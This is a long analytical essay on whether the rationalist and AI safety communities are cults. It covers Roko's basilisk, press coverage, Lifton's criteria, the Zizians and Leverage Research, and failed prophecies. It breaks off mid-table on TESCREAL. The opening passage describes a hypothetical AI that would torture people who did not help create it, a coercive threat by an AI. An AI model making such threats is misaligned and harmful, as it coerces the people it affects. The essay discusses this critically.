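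The last step is the weak one, because once the AI exists, people have either helped or not, and torturing them achieves nothing. The Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk* records that LessWrong users broadly rejected the argument, objecting that such an agent would have no real reason to carry out the threat. Roko had also meant the argument as a reason not to build the sort of AI that Yudkowsky then had in mind. Many retellings reverse this and present it as a threat meant to make people build the AI or donate money.

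Yudkowsky made the idea famous by trying to suppress it. He called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the topic for several years. He later said he had not thought Roko was right, but was shocked that someone who believed he had found a harmful idea would promptly publish it. He also admitted he had handled it foolishly.

In July 2014 Slate published David Auerbach's article "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", with a subtitle that asked why techno-futurists were so freaked out by it. Auerbach wrote that the singularity and the basilisk bring about "the equivalent of God itself". His article put the leader, the god and the threat of damnation into one story in a mainstream magazine. Auerbach did not establish how many LessWrong users believed the argument, and the available evidence suggests very few did. Gwern, a prominent user, thought only a few took it seriously.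 Still, some readers were upset enough to email an editor of RationalWiki, a site critical of the community, even though they knew the idea was silly.

The ban is decent evidence of one man's power over a forum, and of a culture in which people could take a very strange worry seriously. It is poor evidence of a secret doctrine, because cult leaders normally teach their secrets to trusted members, and Yudkowsky wanted nobody to hear this one. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), a blog post, says that the basilisk has since become basically a meme for mocking LessWrong, and that it is unclear how seriously anyone took it.

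### From subculture to political charge

Metz's first long article about the rationalists, published in February 2021, framed them differently. It was about Scott Alexander's blog, *Slate Star Codex*. Alexander had deleted the blog the previous summer because the *Times* planned to print his real surname and he wanted to keep his writing separate from his work as a psychiatrist. According to Aaronson, the article's thesis was that rationalism is a "gateway drug" to dangerous beliefs, particularly those of the far right.

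Aaronson, who had spent many hours helping Metz, did not accuse him of any false statement. His 14 objections are to word choices and omissions. Some are matters of taste, such as his complaint about the phrase "astoundingly verbose". Others are harder to dismiss. Metz called Yudkowsky a "self-described AI researcher" without mentioning that recognised experts such as Stuart Russell credit him with a central role in AI safety. Metz also left out that several rationalists had been right about covid-19 early on, although he had told Aaronson that this was part of why he wanted to write about them.

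The word "cult" became central to the policy debate in June 2023, when Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI, applied it to the whole AI risk movement in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023). Shin (2023) reports in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* that he wrote the 7,000-word essay because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington.

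Andreessen begins the cult passage by listing Californian groups, including the Manson Family, Heaven's Gate and the Peoples Temple. He admits that many cults are harmless, but these three are famous for murder or mass suicide. He then says that AI risk "has developed into a cult", and he thinks this is obvious to everyone in the Bay Area. The passage also links to a LessWrong post about a member's experiences at and around Yudkowsky's institute, so he too draws on what insiders have written about themselves.

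His main evidence is Wikipedia's description of millenarianism, which he copies with AI inserted in square brackets. In his version, the coming transformation of society is the arrival of AI, and the dramatic events that can change the world are AI bans, airstrikes and nuclear strikes. The purified world that follows is "AI bans", under which believers are at least "acknowledged to have been correct all along".

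The first substitution fits fairly well, but the last ones don't. Millenarian believers look forward to a new world, whereas a ban on AI would mostly preserve the present one. The hope that well-designed AI will bring a near-utopia, which some rationalists hold, would have been a better match. The method is also too easy, because much of the same text would describe campaigners against climate change or nuclear weapons if the words in the brackets were changed.

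The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, doesn't think there is any plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he objected that shouting "YOU'RE IN A CULT" does not answer the question. This is slightly unfair to Andreessen, who first offers two arguments. One is that AI is not alive and so has no goals. That misses the core argument for AI risk, which is about systems that make and carry out plans, whether or not they are alive. The other is that the fear is unscientific because nobody has said what evidence would prove it false, which is a reasonable thing to ask of anyone who makes a prediction.

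Andreessen uses the cult passage to explain why people who seem sincere say such extreme things. He says they have "whipped themselves into a frenzy", but this explains their error only to a reader who already believes they have made one. At least one news report gave the label more prominence than his arguments. Silicon Republic's *A16z's Marc Andreessen speaks out against AI doomer cults* put it in the headline, although the cult passage is a small part of the essay.

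*Among the AI Doomsayers* (Marantz, 2024), published in *The New Yorker* in March 2024, portrays the same scene. Its title sounds like a traveller's report on an unfamiliar people, and a "doomsayer" is someone who prophesies disaster. Not all of its subjects took it as an attack. A post on the effective altruism forum, also called *Among the A.I. Doomsayers*, described the article as honest, balanced and even funny. Paul Crowley, who appears in it, was less satisfied, mostly because it concentrated on the people interviewed rather than their ideas. That focus can leave readers not knowing why the subjects are worried, even when a profile is fair and affectionate.

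### Metz and Davis on the Lighthaven article

On 4 August 2025 the *Times* published Metz's *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion*, about Lighthaven, a rationalist-owned campus in Berkeley, and the Secular Solstice, an annual winter gathering with group singing. The solstice gives the comparison with religion a solid basis. Mosaic's *Silicon Valley's Pseudo-Religious Awakening* (2023) quotes the writer Tara Isabella Burton, who attended one in New York for a 2018 article and described a "non-theistic version of Hanukkah" with battery-operated candles. The comparison is not always an insult. Plough's *Simulating Religion* (2018), in which a Christian assesses the rationalists, tells readers who dislike tech culture that their scepticism is "missing something".

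Metz sought outside comment from people who know religion. One was Greg Epstein, a Harvard chaplain, who asked "how much more cult-y does it have to be" to count as a cult, and answered "Not much". According to a commenter under Davis's interview, the others included an archaeologist and a nun who is a theology professor. Epstein trained as clergy for atheists and agnostics, and in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* he finds religious patterns across the whole tech world, so when he compares something to religion he is not necessarily criticizing it.

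It makes sense to ask these people about songs and candles, but they have no special knowledge of whether AI could escape human control. Epstein strayed onto that question when he told Metz that cultish and fundamentalist religions make people ignore present problems for "some fantastical future". Calling that future "fantastical" assumes that the danger is unreal.

Readers interpreted the article very differently. SFist thought it gave the rationalists slightly better publicity than they had been getting, partly because Metz never mentioned the Zizians, a breakaway group linked to several killings. But a summary on a class blog, also titled *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (2025), says that Metz describes the rationalists as "a cult-like group" who expect AI to become a good or evil god. One summary can't show how most people read the article, but it does show how a reader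 can remember a source's opinion as the reporter's.

Eight days after publication, Davis, who has written critically about the community, interviewed Metz on the record. He first asked why the phrase "near-religious concerns about A.I." needed the adjective, since the sentence would be informative without it. Metz replied that he writes for laypeople, who may take a prediction of human extinction at face value. He added that people in the community use the same language or stronger, and that nobody knows how today's technology would reach the point of destroying humanity. He said the argument takes "a leap of faith" on some level.

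Davis's objection to "near-religious" mostly holds. Singing at the solstice may be near-religious, but Metz applied the word to the concerns, and so to the grounds for them. One commenter partly defended the phrase on the grounds that many *Times* readers are religious and may take it to mean only that a belief is about the end of the world and requires a lot from those who hold it.

That defence doesn't cover the audio commentary that went with the article. There Metz said that many in Silicon Valley expect AI to match the human brain soon "even though we have no hard evidence", and called this "an argument based on faith". Davis replied that an uncertain, probabilistic argument is not the same as a leap of faith. He cited METR, a research group that measures the tasks AI can complete by how long they take a human. METR had found that the length of these tasks was doubling every seven months.

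Metz answered that the same group had also found that AI slowed programmers down, and that trends sometimes stop. These were good replies in August 2025, although AI progress has sped up since. But both replies address an argument from evidence, which supports Davis's view that "faith" was the wrong word. Metz also seemed to deny having said "leap of faith", though he had said it shortly before.

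Davis then brought up Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to warn about AI, a story Metz himself broke. Hinton has put his own estimate of the existential threat at more than 50 percent, and he clearly didn't get it from Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fiction. Metz replied that many of Hinton's students disagree with him. Their disagreement bears on whether Hinton is right, but it doesn't answer Davis's point that the fear has sources outside the rationalist community.

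Davis's broadest objection was that the debate is symmetrical, with smart people on both sides, so a news reporter should not single out one side's case as faith. He is right that both sides rely on uncertain arguments, but they differ as social groups. Researchers who see AI as an ordinary technology don't have a campus in Berkeley or a book of solstice songs, and a reporter can fairly report that difference.

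In an email the following week, Davis argued that the religious analogy also fails to explain the community's success. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, author of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, fits the label "techno-religion" much better than Yudkowsky does, but his work did not catch on in the same way. Davis thinks Yudkowsky's philosophy was more credible to people already fluent in science and technology. Michael Vassar, who once ran Yudkowsky's institute, suggested a less flattering explanation, that the market rewards apocalyptic warnings faster than correct predictions. Neither man had much evidence beyond the careers of Kurzweil and Yudkowsky.

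### Why profiles favour people over arguments

Some rationalists attribute articles like these to malice. *The Framers and the Framed*, a blog essay on the 2021 dispute, agrees that Metz misrepresented the community but calls talk of a "hit job" silly and conspiratorial. It quotes the journalist Elizabeth Spiers, who pointed out that a *Times* reporter is probably working on six other stories and has no particular investment in this one. The essay blames the ordinary process of reduction. A reporter has to choose whom to interview and what to ask, then fit the results into a small space, and the frame guides both steps.

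Scenes are more likely than arguments to remain after this process. A candle ceremony takes one sentence to describe and needs no background, while the claim that many different goals would lead an AI to seek power takes several paragraphs to explain, plus more to cover the objections. A reporter can also confirm that people sang at a solstice celebration, but not what a future AI will do.

Editors and sales staff have their own reasons to want a story. The newsletter writer Max Read, who says he has no inside knowledge, guesses that a magazine's special issue on AI comes from advertising and events staff who want a topic to sell ads and events around, articles already in progress and a general sense that the subject is popular. A former *Times* film editor quoted in the blog essay remembered having to plan a "narrative" for a beat up to a year ahead and then find stories to match. One person's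 memory of film coverage is weak evidence about reporting on AI. Still, Metz fit the same community into two different frames within five years.

Journalists can do better, usually when they have more space. The blog essay praises a long 2020 *New Yorker* article by Gideon Lewis-Kraus, which criticised the rationalists but struck most of them as fair. In his review of the journalist Tom Chivers's book *The AI Does Not Hate You*, Aaronson calls the book nearly the only outsider's account that judges the ideas "from true to false, rather than from quirky to offensive". Chivers had studied philosophy and had a whole book to work with.

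Still, there is a strong case for writing about the people. Donors and thinkers from a little-known community helped shape some of the world's most powerful companies, and they now want governments to act on their advice. Metz told Davis that he can tell what someone will do from how close they are to the ideology. If he is right, anyone trying to predict a company's decisions or a new law needs to know about that ideology, even if the danger is imaginary. The blog essay similarly argues that Western reporters are right to give Chinese dissidents far more attention than their numbers would suggest, because the subject matters.

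Davis accepts much of this. He told Metz that he was not demanding a puff piece and that the sociological angle was legitimate. After Metz explained in the interview that trend lines sometimes slow or stop, Davis told him that it "would have been great" to put that in the article, where it would not have taken much space.

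## What a cult is, and how far the record fits

Greg Epstein thinks the rationalists would need "not much" more to count as a cult. Testing that view requires a definition. In everyday use, a cult is a closed group under a controlling leader. That description fits some small groups that came out of the rationalist community much better than it fits the community itself, and it hardly fits the wider AI safety field.

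### Why scholars avoid the word

Sociologists once used "cult" as a neutral technical term. Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge, for example, used "sect" for a group that breaks away from an existing religion and "cult" for one that starts something new, which would make the first Christians a cult. The word took on a different meaning for the public, especially after November 1978, when more than 900 people died at Jonestown, the Peoples Temple's settlement in Guyana. Newspapers and campaigners applied it to hundreds of small, strange groups that otherwise had little in common with Jonestown. Most scholars of religion now prefer "new religious movement", which covers recently founded groups with unconventional beliefs, whether or not they harm anyone.

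Evidence about recruitment also made scholars wary of the popular view that cults brainwash whoever comes near them. The British sociologist Eileen Barker studied the Unification Church, whose members the press called Moonies, for *The Making of a Moonie* (1984). The church's recruitment methods were not irresistible, since about nine in ten people who attended its residential workshops never joined, and most of those who joined left within a couple of years.

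Some sociologists think the neutral term makes it too easy to overlook abuse. One, Benjamin Zablocki, proposed studying how hard it is to leave a group, which he called the exit cost, instead of how people come to join it. The idea is useful because it doesn't depend on whether a group's beliefs are odd or whether it counts as a religion.

### What to measure

The best-known checklist comes from the psychiatrist Robert Lifton. In the 1950s he interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese people who had been through "thought reform", the Chinese Communist programme for remaking people's beliefs in prisons and special colleges. His book *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961) describes eight features of such an environment:

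- **Milieu control:** the group controls what members read and hear, and whom they talk to.
- **Mystical manipulation:** leaders stage experiences that seem spontaneous and appear to confirm the group's higher purpose.
- **Demand for purity:** members divide the world into pure and impure, and feel constant guilt for falling short.
- **Confession:** members must expose their private faults to the group.
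- **Sacred science:** the doctrine is beyond question, yet also supposed to be scientifically exact.
- **Loaded language:** stock phrases bring thinking to an end.
- **Doctrine over person:** when a member's own experience contradicts the doctrine, the member distrusts the experience.
- **Dispensing of existence:** the group decides who has a right to exist.

Lifton set no score at which a group becomes a cult, and mild forms of several features appear in armies, political parties and start-ups, so his list works best as a set of questions about degree. Because it includes little about how a group is organised, four practical measures help to supplement it. How far can one person set the doctrine, expel members and overrule decisions? How much does the group control members' work, housing, money, sleep and relationships? How many friends and sources of information do members have outside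 the group? What would they lose by leaving?

### The Zizians

The worst case is a small group of former rationalists linked to six deaths. Outsiders call them Zizians after Ziz LaSota, a computer engineer whom the authorities describe as their apparent leader. They combine veganism and anarchism with unusual theories of the mind, such as that the two halves of a brain can have different genders and conflicting values.

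LaSota moved to the San Francisco area hoping to join the rationalist and effective altruist movements. She attended events at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on clear thinking, until its staff grew worried about her and stopped inviting her. In 2019 police arrested LaSota and three associates at a protest against a CFAR retreat. An anonymous rationalist then coined the name "Zizians" in a warning that called the group a cult, published about three years before the first death.

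VTDigger (2026), a Vermont news site, describes the deaths as "a string of six homicides" linked to the group. That count includes two of the group's associates, who were not killed by other members. Prosecutors hold members responsible for killing the other four.

| Date | Who died | What prosecutors or witnesses say | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2022 | Emma Borhanian, an associate of the group | Curtis Lind, a landlord in Vallejo, California, said he shot her while several people were attacking him with blades | Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham face a murder charge on the theory that their attack caused her death. Dao's lawyer says Dao is not guilty. Trial due in January 2027 |
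| 31 December 2022 | Richard and Rita Zajko | Someone shot them at their home in Pennsylvania | Prosecutors charged their daughter Michelle in June 2026. She denies killing them |
| 17 January 2025 | Curtis Lind | An attacker stabbed him before he could testify about the 2022 attack | Maximilian Snyder faces a murder charge |
| 20 January 2025 | David Maland, a border agent, and Ophelia Bauckholt, an associate of the group | Teresa Youngblut opened fire at a traffic stop in Vermont, and another agent shot Bauckholt | Youngblut pleaded not guilty and could face execution |

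By late 2026 no court had convicted anyone over any of these deaths. An overview by the Philadelphia public radio station WHYY, *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026), reported that seven members were in jail in three states, all awaiting trial. LaSota was one of them, charged with gun, drug and trespassing offenses but not with any killing. According to The Baltimore Banner, her lawyers say she rejects the name "Zizian" and denies that she and her friends formed a cult. A judge has granted the lawyers' request to have her fitness for trial assessed.

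The case against Michelle Zajko leaves important facts unsettled. The district attorney told reporters that she had not acted alone, and Associated Press (2026) quoted him as leaving open whether she "actually pulled the trigger". Zajko had denied the killings more than a year earlier in a 20-page handwritten statement from jail, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ex-Delco woman linked to extremist group denies killing her parents* (2025). She later suggested that her father might have killed her mother and then himself. In a letter quoted in WHYY's *Member of cultlike Zizian group, a Delco native*, she also complained that the press was treating her friends like "the devil & the Manson family all rolled into one".

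Youngblut's lawyers dispute the official account of the traffic stop. They say agents tried to detain the pair for "alien smuggling" despite knowing that Bauckholt, a German citizen, had a valid visa (Elder-Connors, 2026, *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting*). Another filing questioned the "accuracy and forthrightness" of the officers' accounts (Keays, 2026, *‘Substantial concerns’*). The lawyers were still arguing over preliminary matters in late September, when the court held its first hearing in more than a year (Keays, 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*).

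The word "cult" also played a part in the arrests. In February 2025, a Maryland landowner found LaSota, Zajko and a third associate, Daniel Blank, living in trucks. A state trooper told the landowner to search for "Zizians" online. The trooper later testified that a news article about the deaths, published the day before, had raised his suspicions, and his report referred to the "Zizians Cult". That doesn't make the arrests wrong, since the three were wearing tactical gear with ammunition. But if the trooper learned about the group from the press, his report does little to confirm independently that it was a cult.

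It is unclear whether the group had a controlling leader. Snyder, whom prosecutors accuse of the most deliberate of the killings, seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog. From jail he dictated a letter to Yudkowsky, saying that he had once followed him but no longer did. Yudkowsky refused to read it.

### Leverage Research

Leverage Research, founded in 2011 and led by Geoff Anders, studied psychology and history, among other subjects. The evidence against it is mainly former members' accounts. Zoe Curzi published the best known in October 2021, describing serious psychological harm, pressure to keep quiet and a growing belief in demons. Anders apologised to her publicly. Leverage commissioned an inquiry, which reported in 2022 that a small number of members had very bad experiences, but most valued their time there overall. An inquiry commissioned by its own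 subject deserves some suspicion, but others found the same split.

The fullest later account is Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, published in the magazine *Asterisk* in August 2025. Brennan, a rationalist, interviewed ten people associated with the Zizians, Leverage and similar groups, as well as others who remembered the community's early days. The interviewees included Brennan's exes and former clients. This closeness is an obvious source of bias, but it also gave Brennan access to people who would have avoided a newspaper reporter.

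Leverage began with a theory that claimed to explain how a person's goals and beliefs fit together. Members drew charts of their own minds and practised "belief reporting", which meant firmly intending to tell the truth and then saying whatever they "really" believed. Someone who reported not loving their partner might end the relationship, even if they were only annoyed that day. This is close to Lifton's "doctrine over person".

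The theory turned out to be incomplete, so some members tried bodywork and came to think that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes demons, at first as a metaphor. Later, many of them came to believe the occult was a real way to manipulate the subconscious, and members had to work around other people's beliefs in magic to decide whose turn it was to buy groceries. The organisation eventually broke into factions that fought each other with occult rituals.

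Nobody at Leverage seems to have planned this. Brennan's interviewees insisted there was no single wrongdoer, and a trainer who broke someone down in a six-hour session might be having panic attacks from her own sessions. Living together had looked like a sensible way to save money, but Leverage also provided meals, transport, therapy and help with the mail, so some people were helpless when they left. Research groups kept secrets from one another, so the healthier groups couldn't notice what was going wrong in the others. Groups with a practical aim, such as launching a cryptocurrency, stayed fairly normal.

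### The misconduct reports of 2023

Two magazines investigated the larger community in early 2023. In February, Charlotte Alter reported in *TIME* on interviews with more than 30 current and former effective altruists and people close to them. Seven women alleged misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. In March, Ellen Huet reported in *Bloomberg Businessweek* that eight women alleged widespread sexual misconduct in overlapping AI safety circles and said that others had often played it down.

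Most of this remains allegation, and many of the women spoke anonymously because they feared for their careers. But a board member of Effective Ventures UK, a charity at the centre of the effective altruism movement, publicly admitted that he was the man in one of the *TIME* accounts. He apologised and resigned. Neither article reported a court finding against the movement's leaders.

An earlier case involved Black Lotus, a Burning Man camp led by Brent Dill, whom Brennan describes as an alleged rapist. After women accused Dill of abuse in 2018, CFAR barred him and published an account of its mistakes in handling him. It had previously relied on a panel whose members investigated complaints about people they knew socially.

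Defenders of the community replied that it had already banned some of the accused men, and that neither article compared its rate of misconduct with the rate elsewhere. Both points are fair, but neither fully answers the women who said that people who complained suffered for it. When the same few people influence jobs, grants, housing and friendships, someone with a complaint has a lot to lose. Leaving also becomes harder, even if nobody intends that. The same can happen in a university department or a small industry, so this kind of misconduct is evidence of poorly checked power more than of a cult.

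### Why the small groups went wrong

Academics who study abusive groups often treat their beliefs as secondary, and put the control down to threats, exhaustion and isolation. Brennan thinks this is wrong for the rationalist groups, where the beliefs were the main cause. The chief example is the Zizians' version of decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

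1. People make threats because they expect the victim to give in.
2. If they could predict that a victim would fight back at any cost, threatening would be pointless.
3. A rational person should therefore be someone who always escalates when threatened, even when giving in would be better on that particular occasion.

The policy works only if other people know about it and believe it. A landlord asking for overdue rent doesn't know that his tenants have adopted it, so it can't deter him and leaves only the escalation. Brennan points out that the Zizians argued for this theory long before any violence. The argument from Snyder's case is also good, because nobody could deprive him of sleep or cut him off from his friends. Still, the argument assumes that the defendants did what prosecutors allege, which the courts have yet to decide. Brennan calls any account of the group's inner life speculative,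 partly because it has no former members to interview, although one of the 2019 protesters told *Rolling Stone* they had broken with the others in 2022.

Brennan also describes more ordinary causes. Yudkowsky's Sequences seem to promise that readers can learn to think better, solve their problems and join a small elite that shapes the future. This promise most attracts people with the most serious problems. Many members of the failed groups were poor, traumatised or mentally ill, and many were transgender people whose families had cut them off. They found a community of ordinary people whose techniques were not much better than a statistics course and a good therapy workbook, and some went looking for someone who would keep the promise.

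Distrust of experts made this worse. Jessica Taylor, the former employee of Yudkowsky's institute, told Brennan that rationalists "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities". Rationalists also admire "taking ideas seriously", which means acting on everything a belief implies, and "agency", which means pursuing goals even when that means breaking the usual rules. Both virtues probably helped them to be right early about covid-19, but they became dangerous when people acted on a theory borrowed from a charismatic friend.

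Belief in AI catastrophe also contributed, mainly by raising the stakes. Someone who expects extinction soon, and can't get a job preventing it, may join almost any project that seems to help. Dill persuaded some people that he was a genius who would achieve great things once he stopped being depressed, and that almost any sacrifice for him was therefore worthwhile. A person familiar with the Zizians told Brennan that such stakes make small things seem very big, and can make a gunfight seem no bigger than an argument about the dishes.

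The most useful part of the article compares these groups with similar ones that did not go wrong. Benton House, the first rationalist group house, also recruited idealistic and sometimes unhappy young people. Mike Blume arrived there depressed and unemployed, and got out of bed by telling himself the whole future depended on it. He learned to program, found a job and now donates to charity. When Brennan asked people about daily life, those from Benton House mentioned driving lessons and cooking thirty eggs in a wok, while those from the failed groups described ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip was a sign of selfishness.

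Brennan concludes that groups stay healthy when they have a task at which they can visibly succeed or fail, and go wrong when they mostly discuss their members' minds. This difference explains more than vulnerability or fear of AI does, because Benton House had both. But the conclusion rests on a few cases, and the direction of cause is uncertain, since a group already in trouble may spend more time talking about itself.

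One interviewee suggested that rationalists may be no more dysfunctional than other people, only "more interestingly dysfunctional". Murder rates can't easily settle whether that is true. The United States has about 5 murders a year for every 100,000 people. At that rate, over 15 years there would be roughly seven or eight murders in a community of 10,000 people, and one or two in a community of 2,000. Prosecutors attribute four killings to the Zizians. Programmers and graduates kill far less often than average, so four is probably high for a community of either size. But all four are attributed to one small circle, and nobody has counted how many abusive groups come out of churches, start-ups or yoga studios.

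Yudkowsky had seen some of the danger early. In December 2007 he wrote a series of essays on how groups go bad, including *Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult*. He argued that groups slide towards cultishness by default, just as an unplugged refrigerator warms up, and that a good cause or intelligent members won't prevent it. In *Affective Death Spirals* he described the mechanism. People who love an idea accept flattering claims about it too easily, each new claim makes them love it more, and eventually it seems to explain everything. His remedy was to judge each claim separately instead of accepting it because of the whole idea's appeal.

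In another essay, *Uncritical Supercriticality*, he insisted that a bad argument gets a counterargument and never a bullet. In *Cultish Countercultishness* he discussed newcomers who nervously ask whether a group is a cult, and argued that fear of looking like one can itself stop people thinking clearly. The essays are good evidence that he was not trying to build a movement that would obey him. They can't show that he avoided building one, because people can admire a founder for warning them not to worship him. His conduct, as Brennan describes it, is stronger evidence. He keeps his distance from community organisations, surrounds himself with people who disagree with him and discourages isolation.

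### Three levels compared

In 1972 the sociologist Colin Campbell used the term "cultic milieu" for a loose pool of people who distrust official knowledge and trade unorthodox ideas. Small cults keep forming from this pool and breaking up, but the pool itself has no leader or membership. If the rationalists are such a milieu, it is not surprising that cults form among them even though the wider group is not a cult.

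Open dissent is common in the Berkeley core, the people who live, work and socialise around LessWrong, CFAR, Yudkowsky's institute and Lighthaven. In 2022 Yudkowsky posted a long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, replied on LessWrong with a long list of disagreements, which became one of the most popular posts in the site's history. In a 2012 survey of the site's members, only about one in seven respondents thought AI was the most likely cause of a catastrophe that would kill most of humanity this century, and engineered pandemics were the most common answer. Many more would probably choose AI now, but if members had taken their opinions from Yudkowsky, they would have answered differently even then.

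Former members' accounts are less reassuring. In 2021 Taylor wrote about her time at and around Yudkowsky's institute, in the LessWrong post that Andreessen later linked to. She described secrecy, extreme pressure and her own psychotic episode, and saw similarities with Leverage. Other members disputed much of this in hundreds of comments. It counts in the community's favour that the argument took place in public on its own website, but that doesn't mean the problem was fixed.

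The wider field includes campaigners and people in university groups, company teams and government institutes, many of whom have never been to Berkeley. In 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at Yudkowsky's institute, surveyed 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Only 44 replied, but their estimates of the chance of catastrophe ranged from below 1 percent to above 90 percent. People in the field also work for rival employers and disagree about whether to pause AI at all.

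The table applies the four practical measures and then the rest of Lifton's list. Milieu control appears under isolation.

| Measure | Small offshoots | Berkeley core | Wider AI safety field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central authority | Strong in Black Lotus, diffuse in Leverage, disputed for the Zizians | Moderate: Yudkowsky has great prestige but does not run the community | Weak: many rival institutions |
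| Control of daily life | Strong at Leverage | Weak to moderate: work, housing and dating overlap | Weak: mostly ordinary jobs |
| Isolation | Strong: Zizians cut off friends, and Leverage kept secrets | Weak to moderate: close-knit, but argues in public | Weak |
| Cost of leaving | High, above all for people with no home or money of their own | Moderate: friends and income may go together | Low to moderate: a few funders matter a lot, but skills transfer |
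| Mystical manipulation | Partial: occult practices at Leverage | Weak: the Solstice is openly a performance | No clear sign |
| Demand for purity | Strong: constant worry about being a bad person | Moderate: some feel guilty for not preventing extinction | Weak |
| Confession | Strong: very long sessions about members' minds | Weak to moderate: CFAR sometimes blurred teaching and therapy | No clear sign |
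| Sacred science | Strong: private theories of mind and decision | Moderate: the Sequences carry weight, but members dispute them | Weak: estimates of the danger differ enormously |
| Loaded language | Strong | Moderate: heavy jargon, though often used to argue | Mostly technical terms |
| Doctrine over person | Strong | Moderate: members admire acting on surprising conclusions | Weak |
| Dispensing of existence | Possible for the Zizians, if the charges are true | No clear sign | No clear sign |

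These ratings are judgements, and someone who had been badly treated in Berkeley might reasonably raise several in the middle column. Even then, that column would describe an intense subculture with too much overlap between work and private life. Calling the whole field a cult because of the first column is a mistake, similar to calling environmentalism a terrorist movement because some environmentalists have planted bombs.

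The levels are not fully separate, though. Leverage organised early effective altruism conferences, and the Centre for Effective Altruism now lists its dealings with Leverage on a public page of mistakes. Brennan also suspects that the larger community sometimes made isolation worse. Leverage members got tired of defending their employer at parties, so they stopped going. Brennan therefore advises staying friends with people in a troubled group and talking to them about normal things.

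### When predictions fail

People who make the cult comparison often predict that believers will hold on, and even recruit harder, when the world fails to end. This prediction comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They studied the followers of Dorothy Martin, a woman near Chicago who said that beings from space had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue the faithful beforehand. Observers joined the group under false pretences to see what would happen.

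The three psychologists expected a failed prophecy to increase recruitment under five conditions. Believers must be deeply convinced, and must have done something for the belief that is hard to undo, such as leaving a job. The belief must be specific enough for events to refute it, and believers must recognise that events have done so. They also need support from one another. According to the book, no saucer came, Martin received a message that the group's faith had saved the world, and people who had avoided publicity began telephoning newspapers. The psychologists thought that seeking converts reduced the discomfort of holding a belief that the facts contradict, because the belief would feel truer if more people could be persuaded.

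Yudkowsky proposed a different explanation in his 2007 essay *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*. When a prophecy fails, the least committed members leave first, which raises the average conviction of those who remain even if no individual becomes more convinced, just as a liquid cools when its fastest molecules escape. He applied this to any group whose moderates leave, and it would be fair to worry about the same effect in his own group.

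Thomas Kelly then challenged the facts in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), using newly unsealed papers from Festinger's archive. He found that Martin's group had been looking for converts well before the date, and that most members gave up their beliefs soon after it. Martin recanted and the group dissolved. The observers had also interfered badly. They invented psychic messages, and Riecken posed as a spiritual authority. He later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climax of the story.

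Kelly also says that the psychologists knew their central claims were false. This is harder to prove than the interference, but the interference is damaging enough, because if researchers helped to produce the behaviour they described, the case can't show what believers do when left alone. Kelly's account does not mean that everybody gives up, however. Martin went on receiving messages from space under another name, Sister Thedra, until she died in 1992.

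Many followers of the American preacher William Miller left after Christ did not return on 22 October 1844, as they had expected, but a remnant decided that the date had marked an event in heaven, and some of them founded the Seventh-day Adventist Church. When the sociologist Lorne Dawson reviewed the research in 1999, he found that most of the groups studied had survived, usually by reinterpreting the prophecy. Bursts of new recruitment were much less common. The popular version of Festinger's theory therefore has weak support, although there is good evidence that some believers will explain away a failure.

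That observation does apply to Yudkowsky's early career. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, listed Yudkowsky's old predictions in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he thought his small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Neither prediction came true. He kept warning of extinction, but his account of the cause changed.

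Yudkowsky has disowned much of what he wrote in those years, which would be consistent with either learning from mistakes or protecting a belief. Events around him are easier to interpret. Garfinkel published his list on the effective altruism forum to persuade readers to defer to Yudkowsky less. The AI safety field grew fastest after about 2022, when language models became far more capable, so its growth followed a change that people outside the group could see.

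AI 2027's dates have moved earlier as well as later, unlike those of a prophecy that is only ever postponed. The claim that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence has no date, so it is harder to test and doesn't quite meet Festinger's third condition, that events could refute the belief. Believers could keep holding it through decades of harmless progress by saying that nobody has built superintelligence yet. Kelly's findings suggest that most of them wouldn't. If AI stalled for many years, people would more likely move to other jobs, as most of Martin's followers went back to their lives.

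## The same charge made against the people building AI

Some critics apply the religious comparison to the people racing to build AGI. They describe executives, investors and engineers as believers who expect a machine to solve humanity's problems, and they say the people who fear extinction belong to the same faith. Kris Yotam's wiki reports that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru has likened the quarrel between the two camps to a secular religion that sells both utopia and apocalypse.

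The pairing is older than the AI industry. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing as a wartime codebreaker, wrote in 1965 that a machine far cleverer than any human could design still better machines, and so would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. The science journalist Adam Becker quotes this passage in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a chapter of his book *More Everything Forever*.

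### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres gave the comparison its best-known form in 2023, when they began using the acronym TESCREAL for seven ideologies they see behind the pursuit of AGI. Torres's Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* explains each one.

| Ideology | Central idea | Part it plays in the thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to become "posthuman", with much longer lives and greater abilities | The backbone of the whole bundle |
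| Extropianism | Free markets and perpetual progress will bring the posthuman future | The first organised transhumanist movement, from the late 1980s |
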